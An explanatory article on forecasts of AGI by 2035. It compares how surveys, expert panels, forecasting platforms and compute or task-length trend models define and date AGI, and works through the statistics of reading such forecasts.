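# Forecasts of AGI by 2035, and how far to trust language models that predict AI progress

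## What does a forecast of AGI by 2035 actually claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, from programming and accounting to planning and research. To forecast when it will arrive, researchers survey experts, online platforms pool volunteers' guesses, and modellers extend trends in computing power and test results. Increasingly, people also ask language models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The answers range from the next few years to the next century.

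Some of that range comes from differences in what people mean by "AGI". Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning "has slipped" since it appeared only in technical papers. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2035" may be predicting quite different things, and an apparent disagreement may only be a difference in definitions.

### Event, probability, date

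A forecast that anyone can check gives an event with a test for whether it has happened, a probability, and a date. An example is "There is a 60% chance that a system will pass this exam by 31 December 2035." Public statements about AGI often leave out at least one of these. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he expected AGI within two to three years, and that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His statement gives a date and a rough event but no probability, so a reader can't tell whether he would be surprised if 2030 arrived without AGI or whether he meant something like a 60% chance.

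The date in a forecast can also be ambiguous. "By 2035" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. A company may also have a system for months before the public hears of it, and longer before anyone can buy it, so a forecaster has to say which of those moments counts.

### The main tests

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of AI researchers, uses a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". This is a severe test because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring as well as office work. A system that could do any remote job but couldn't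 perform surgery would fall short of HLMI, though it would arguably count as AGI.

The same survey has a second milestone, full automation of labor. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and the milestone is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. This definition also concerns feasibility, so the milestone can be reached before anyone builds the machines.

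The dates by which respondents gave the two milestones a 50% chance are about 70 years apart, even though the milestones are nearly the same event on paper, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the labor question, respondents also dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking of such a job led them to give later dates for the automation of all labor. A date from this survey means little unless the reader knows which question it answers.

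Metaculus, a platform where volunteers submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, builds its tests largely out of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Its older question dates from January 2020 and asks for a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
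- score 90% on Winograd problems, which turn on working out what a word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus first published the question as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now lists it as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An old "Metaculus date for AGI" may therefore be a forecast of what the platform now calls weakly general AI. Written tests also become outdated. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous", which does not help anyone who has to judge a Turing test "of the type that would win" that medal.

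A harder Metaculus question is about the first "general AI system" rather than the first "weakly general" one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a rival platform, lists the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges instructed to identify it as an AI, and assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from human-readable instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The wording has since changed, and the February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* omits the 75% floor. A system can qualify through a demonstration, a credible statement by its developers, or a majority vote of the question's author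 and two AI experts he picks. The question resolves to the date the system was first publicly described.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from a careers charity, fairly criticizes this test as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that already does remote office work could still fail on the model car. But nothing on the list requires a system to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system might pass everything and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

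The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), defines AGI by how well it performs in human jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote in the same post sets a higher bar, "top human performance".) Technically, the panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

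The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios and timeline models, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone concerns one profession in one kind of firm, and it matters to the group because AI that writes code can speed up the development of better AI. In its August 2026 update, the group reserves "AGI" for a much stronger system, one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A headline that presented the Automated Coder date as the group's AGI date would make its AGI forecast look earlier than it is.

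OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or who decides. This vagueness mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. The two companies at one point agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the history of the AGI clause, said in April 2026 that it was no longer in effect.

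### Capability, deployment and social effect

Nearly all of these tests concern what machines can do. They don't measure whether businesses adopt the machines, or whether wages, output or politics then change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

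HLMI and full automation of labor are defined by capability, because forecasters are explicitly told to ignore adoption. The Automated Coder is too, since it requires only that a company would prefer the AI to its engineers, whether or not it dismisses any of them. LEAP's definition goes slightly beyond capability by requiring that the system be on sale at an affordable price, though nobody need have bought it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the same panel about social effect, specifically how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a technology of the decade and electricity is a technology of the century. A forecast of AI's social effect can't substitute for a date of AGI, or vice versa.

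### What a median leaves out

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive gives some probability to every possible year. These probabilities form a distribution, and its median is the year by which the running total reaches 50%. Researchers usually collect only a few points on this distribution. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves.

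Forecasts even depend on whether the question asks for a number of years or a probability. Half of the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years. The other half were given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the first group reached a 50% chance 17 years out and the second group 34 years out. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the form of the question alone accounts for the doubling.

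Suppose that the form is settled and two forecasters agree on the median. At the end of 2026 both say seven years, so the end of 2033. Both think of the wait as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This is a reasonable shape for the purpose, because the event can't happen in the past but could come very late. Taking twice as long as the median is then exactly as likely as taking half as long or less, if "twice" also includes everything beyond it. The forecasters differ only in the spread of the bell curve, usually written σ: 0.5 for one and 1.2 for the other. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

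Φ( ln(*t* / 7) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The end of 2035 is nine years away, and ln(9/7) is about 0.25. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.50, and Φ of that is 69%. Dividing by 1.2 gives 0.21, and so 58%. The same sum for other years gives this:

| Chance of AGI by the end of | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.6% | 15% |
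| 2030 | 13% | 32% |
| 2033 | 50% | 50% |
| 2035 | 69% | 58% |
| 2050 | 99% | 85% |

The two forecasts differ greatly for a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within two years, since one forecaster puts the chance at about 1 in 160 and the other at about 1 in 7. A newspaper would still report that they agree. It is also hard to say which forecaster expects AGI sooner, because the one with the narrow spread gives a higher chance by 2035 but a much lower chance by 2028.

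The spread also determines how much a forecast should change as time passes without AGI. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI or any other relevant news. The narrow forecaster had put almost no probability on those two years, so their median moves later by about ten days. The wide forecaster had put 15% on them and must remove it and rescale the rest, which moves the median from the end of 2033 to the autumn of 2035 and lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 from 58% to 51%. A forecaster's median can therefore move later even if their view of how AI works hasn't changed.

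Real distributions tend to have a long right-hand tail, like this example. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecasters' median for the "weakly general" question was April 2027. They put a quarter of their probability before January 2026 and a quarter after June 2030, including 2.3% after 2200.

### Forecasts with an "if"

Many AGI forecasts are conditional, meaning that they give the probability of the event if something else holds. The HLMI question, for example, includes an instruction to assume undisrupted science. The AI Futures Project now makes its dates conditional on a stronger assumption, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it, for instance. The group says it was unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

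To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader also needs the probability that the condition fails and the probability of AGI by 2035 if it does. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance if progress is not interrupted and a 20% chance if it is, and thinks an interruption has a 20% chance. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If the forecaster publishes only the 70%, readers have to guess the other two numbers, and those who treat 70% as the unconditional probability overstate what the forecaster believes.

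LEAP's dates for AGI are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that condition, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and may not describe any one panelist.

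### Keeping score

A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, because events given a 70% chance should still fail to happen about 30% of the time. But a forecaster's record can be checked for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened. Judging this with any confidence takes dozens of resolved forecasts. Calibration alone is also a low bar, since someone who gives every question the long-run average can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

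The Brier score rewards calibration and also the willingness to move away from the average when there is reason to. It is the mean of the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 90%, 60% and 20% to three events and only the first happens, the squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A bolder forecaster who said 100%, 100% and 0% would have been exactly right twice but scored 0.33, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

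We can't yet use any of this to tell who is right about 2035, because there is no outcome to put in the formula. "AGI by the end of 2035" can resolve as true on any day before then, but as false only once the year is over. If AGI has arrived by then, the two forecasters in the table score 0.10 and 0.18, and the narrow forecast wins. If it hasn't, they score 0.48 and 0.34, and the wide forecast wins. Either way, we would learn little about their skill from a single outcome.

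Questions that resolve sooner, such as AGI by 2028 or a benchmark record by next summer, give some evidence of forecasting skill, but less than the number of questions suggests. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, an essay on scoring forecasting tournaments, explains that correlated questions reveal less about skill than independent ones do. Questions about AI progress are heavily correlated. Someone who happened to assume fast progress will do well on 20 of them in a fast year and badly on all 20 in a slow one. The survey milestones are also harder to score than Metaculus or LEAP questions, because nobody is responsible for ruling on whether HLMI has become feasible.

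### Language models as forecasters

A language model is a program, in practice a very large neural network, that produces text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks for the chance of AGI by 2035, the model generates "40%" by the same process as any other words. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 that answers from memory in December 2026 lacks almost a year of events and may answer as though they had not happened. Many products add search software, which finds web pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. Search doesn't change the trained network, but it lets the answer draw on recent news, and the answer then depends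 partly on which pages the search found. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question on the same day and get forecasts based on different evidence, because only one of them had search switched on.

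## What do surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say about 2035?

The best-known AGI dates based on human judgment come from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the LEAP panel and Metaculus. Their headline figures are medians, so readers usually have to work out the probability of AGI by 2035 from other points on the probability curve. The result depends heavily on how the organizers turned individual guesses into that curve.

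### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author it could contact who had published in the previous year at five large AI conferences or in one journal. It contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered.

The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This skewed curve starts at zero, has a long tail to the right, and gives a probability for all the other years. The researchers then average all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer, and it may be a year that no respondent gave.

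For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They report a 10% chance of full automation of labor by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so the chance by the end of 2035 is below 10%. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, shows the chance of HLMI passing 20% in 2031. A straight line from there to 50% in 2047 gives about 28% by the end of 2035.

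Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own specialty had covered since they entered it, then extrapolated at the same pace. If a specialty had covered a third of the distance in 10 years, it would need another 20. The median estimate was 19 more years, or about 2042, which is fairly close to the HLMI date and far from the one for full automation. However, the method ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

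AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median forecast had moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. A median of 2042 puts the chance of HLMI by 2035 below 50%, though probably above the previous wave's 28%. The answers were 21 months old when released, so they predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The same wave's forecast that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty already looks far too late, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

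Over the four waves, the median HLMI date went from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042, though Portfolio gives 2059 for the second wave. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and about half of that reduction came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but those from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the change of sample doesn't explain the drop. The dates for full automation of labor moved less steadily, from 2136 to 2164, 2116 and 2098.

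### Naming a year or naming a probability

The respondents who named probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as those who named years, and the gap appears even in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates. In the group that named years, the middle respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. In the group that named probabilities, the middle respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The two groups also seem very far apart on full automation of labor. The middle answer was a 50% chance after 70 years in the first group and a 10% chance within 50 years in the second.

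One possible reason is that asking for the 50% or 90% date implies that such a date exists. People who doubt that machines will ever do all human work can answer 0% when asked for a probability, but have to invent an enormous number of years when asked for a date. Some evidently did, because the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Others may have given a more ordinary number just to get past the question, which would make the group look more confident than it is.

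The form in which respondents give probabilities is more useful for a forecast about 2035, because it includes a question about the next 10 years, which in October 2023 meant the period to 2033. The mean answer for HLMI was 18% and the median was 10%. For full automation of labor, the mean was 6%, and at least half of the respondents answered 0%.

### From individual answers to one curve

Adamczewski also checked the two processing steps, the fit and the average. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In about the worst 15% of cases, the fitted curve misses one of them badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

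The choice between mean and median matters much more. On the ten-year question about HLMI, the 15th-percentile answer was 0%, the median 10% and the 85th-percentile answer 50%. The high answers pull the mean up to 18%. For dates far in the future, most answers are close to 100%, and a minority of low ones pulls the mean below the median. AI Impacts uses means, which raises its figure for 2035.

Neither choice is clearly right. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into about 1.0%, while the ordinary average is about 5% in both cases. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so the method doesn't work on this survey without arbitrary trimming.

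Adamczewski's headline figure uses medians and pools the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, since he regards them as two wordings of one question. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Pooling is debatable when the two questions give medians about 70 years apart, because the result doesn't answer either question as respondents understood it. Adamczewski pools them because he expects readers to remember only one number, the earlier one, however the results are presented. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

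The same set of answers can therefore support "about 28% by 2035", "below 20%" or "below 10%", depending on the milestone and the averaging. The respondents also disagree widely. On the pooled question, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The narrow band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely the respondents agree.

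### Who answers the survey

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If people who are excited or worried about AI are more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey, its forecast dates will be too early. Scientific American reported the suspicion of bias in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about the survey's figures on human extinction.

Grace replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median extinction risk. A 15% response rate is also normal for a mailing of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median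 rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was about 10%.

This is a good defense of the extinction figures but a weaker one of the dates, because researchers can be excited about AI, and keen to answer, without ever having worried about extinction. Their answers could make the survey's date too early, but the evidence Grace gives on dates suggests the opposite bias. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier and responded at 84% of the average rate, so a complete response from them would have moved the date slightly earlier.

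In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, one reader suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them about $100 each, roughly double the actual payment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how large the non-response bias might be. Nobody can measure it without the missing answers, which could change the result considerably. For example, respondents who were asked about a ten-year period gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an average chance of 18%. If the 85% who did not respond would have said 10% on average, the average for the whole field would be about 11%. There would be no bias if they would also have said 18% on average.

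Even if everyone surveyed had responded, researchers at frontier AI companies would probably be underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues, as Portfolio reports from the 2024 results. Respondents are also paid whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

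### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panelists and surveys them repeatedly, so it can ask more elaborate questions than AI Impacts can. Panelists answered the eighth survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's test for AGI compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work. It uses their 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise when AI makes professionals more productive.

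The estimate of roughly 40% by 2050 comes from multiplying two panel medians, the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the 50% chance by 2050 if it does arrive by then. For a single forecaster the multiplication is exact, but three imaginary experts show how it can go wrong for a panel:

| | Chance before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% | 76% |
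| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the median of the first column (80%) by that of the second (50%) gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 25%. Multiplying medians works if the experts rank in the same order on both questions. If the second and third experts swapped their answers in the second column, the overall chances would be 76%, 40% and 15%, with a median of 40%. People who think AGI is more likely probably also expect it sooner, so 40% may not be far off, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

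The earliest date in the institute's summary is 2039, by which the experts give a 25% chance of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Estimating their chance for 2035 requires assuming a distribution for the waiting time. A lognormal distribution that matches their 25% chance by 2039 and their median of 2050 gives about 14% by the end of 2035. Multiplying that by the 80% chance they give AGI of arriving before 2100 brings it to about 11%. Superforecasters also give AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and their conditional median is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

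Other answers from the same wave help explain why the date is so late. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030 (AI nearly reached the experts' end-of-2026 forecast on this measure while the survey was still open). The same panel expects AGI to take another two decades after that. Evidently its members think AI could do long programming tasks well before it can outperform the top 10% of lawyers, managers and other knowledge workers.

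The experts still expect some significant change before AGI arrives. On average they give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important a technology as agriculture, while their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of that difference may come from comparing a mean with a median. Some panelists may also expect enormous effects from systems that still fail the AGI test in a few occupations.

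A panel's median forecast also leaves out how much the panel's members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in the experts' forecasts into the uncertainty that each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. Across all questions, each accounts for roughly half, so treating the panel as a single person with the median view would leave out about half of the variation.

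### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when a majority of its panel agrees that it has. The panel might agree well after the event, if people are slow to accept it or argue about a few occupations that are hard to automate, or too early, if they are excited about an impressive new product. The panel that votes in 2050 is also unlikely to consist of the same people as today's. AI Impacts avoids these problems because it never resolves its questions.

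An earlier LEAP question had a more serious problem of this kind. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. It then reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose every panelist is certain that exactly 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid". The average answer is then 30%, even though every panelist is sure that most will choose something else. The institute accepted the point and reworded its report.

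The same post objects to the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one describes something close to AGI by 2030. A panelist who expected less than that had to divide votes among three descriptions that all went too far. The 2026 AGI question is better on both counts. It asks for the probability that a majority will agree, and allows the answer that this won't happen before 2100. The result is still a forecast of opinion, though, so its date is best read as the time by which AGI will be hard to deny.

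### Metaculus

Metaculus members can change their forecasts on any day, and the platform combines them into a running median that can shift much faster after news than survey results can. Grace and colleagues note that this median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, which cut the wait from 16 years to about 6. These figures appear to be for the harder question, which includes the model car and the two-hour Turing test, because the median for the "weakly general" question was already April 2027 in August 2025.

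A median of 2031 means a chance of more than 50% by 2035. For the weakly general question, the chance was above 75%, since the forecasters put only a quarter of their probability after June 2030. Both figures are more than a year old, and these forecasts change quickly.

In principle, Metaculus has better incentives than either survey, because members earn points for accuracy. The incentive is weaker for questions about the 2030s, since members may wait many years for the points that depend on the outcome. The membership is a bigger concern, because anyone can join and 80,000 Hours thinks the people who forecast AGI there are unusually interested in AI.

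A separate survey from 2022 gives some idea of how much forecasts depend on who is asked. It had 33 superforecasters use Metaculus's definition of AGI, and their median estimate was a 25% chance by 2048. A year later, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance by 2039. Some of the gap is due to timing, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, but the definition was the same, so wording can't explain it. Superforecasters have since given higher odds. Their 2026 LEAP answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, although for a different test of AGI.

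### Comparing the figures

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the results. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. So about two thirds thought that AGI was already here or would arrive by 2031. That share isn't the probability of AGI by 2031, because the poll didn't record how sure anyone was. The poll was also small and used a looser definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The definition clearly had a large effect on the results, since about a fifth of the researchers said that AGI already existed.

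The scope of the definitions doesn't explain why the researchers' median for HLMI is 2042 while the LEAP experts' median for AGI is 2050, even on the condition that AGI arrives this century. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so it should arrive later than LEAP's AGI, which covers only non-physical work. But the researchers were told to think about feasibility and to assume undisrupted science, and AI Impacts averages in a way that favors early dates. LEAP also requires a product on the market and a majority of the panel to recognize it. These differences would all make the researchers' date earlier than LEAP's, but nobody has measured whether they are large enough to explain the gap, or whether the two groups hold different views.

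In the table below, 28% and 11% are the interpolations worked out above. The other entries for 2035 are limits that follow from published points. A blank means no figure is available.

| Source | Test | Date of answers | Median | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | about 28% |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labor | October 2023 | 2116 | below 10% |
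| Adamczewski | Both milestones pooled | October 2023 | 2073 | below 20% |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 | |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | Full automation of labor | December 2024 | 2098 | |
| LEAP experts | Non-physical work, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | about 11% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Non-physical work, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | |
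| Superforecasters, via 80,000 Hours | Metaculus definition of AGI | 2022 | after 2048 | below 25% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2025 | 2031 | above 50% |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2025 | April 2027 | above 75% |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | Wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | | |

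## How are AGI dates calculated from trends in compute and task length?

Modellers calculate a date for AGI from a trend, whereas surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's guesses. They pick something measurable, such as the computing power used to train an AI or the length of the tasks it can finish, and estimate how fast it grows. Then they decide what level would amount to AGI and work out when the trend reaches it. Most of the disagreement is about the level and the growth rate.

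### Compute and brains

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that building it mainly requires training a system with enough computing power, or compute. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

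She first estimated how much compute would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, using biology as a guide. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to four anchors in between, three of which are estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. Weighting the six gave her a probability distribution for the compute required.

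The other steps turn the requirement into a date. Better algorithms lower the requirement every year, chips get cheaper, and companies spend more. The date is the year when the largest training run anyone would pay for meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is a million times today's largest run, which is about 20 doublings. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, chips double what a dollar buys every 2.5 years, and budgets double every 5 years, the three together provide one doubling a year and the gap closes in 20 years. At that pace, it would take 56 years to get from Cotra's lowest anchor to her highest, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets.

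Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI in 2020 was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. The date moved partly because she changed the target to AI that could automate research, which she had come to think would be transformative soon afterwards. She also thought it more likely that kinds of training that need relatively little compute would be enough.

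Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Cotra fixed in advance how fast algorithms and chips improve. In Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of the research, so algorithms and chips improve faster as AI becomes more capable. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

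Checking such models against recent AI systems requires data on how capability rises with compute, and public data on this have become very scarce. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast but became an audit of the data. It covered a selection of 62 systems, of which only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a measured time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026.

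### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters have since switched to task length, which outsiders can measure without knowing how a company trained its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mostly about software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test could measure both a 2019 model and a 2025 one. The easiest set has 66 one-step jobs that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest has machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

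Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR's post of the same name (2025) suggests why: AI agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than with the skill or knowledge that any one step needs. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where p is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 1, it succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2.5 hours. The hours are always a person's, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 10 hours, and it may well finish in a few minutes.

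METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was about seven months since 2019, though Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) cites three months for 2024 alone. People quote different doubling times partly because they start the line in different years.

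The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR (2026), the doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives 137, so the change of tasks could account for most of the apparent speed-up. However, the 1.2 estimate is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

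The tasks may also have made growth in 2024 look faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range before early 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes. Some of the doublings from that period required little improvement, so a trend line that includes them may be too steep for forecasting.

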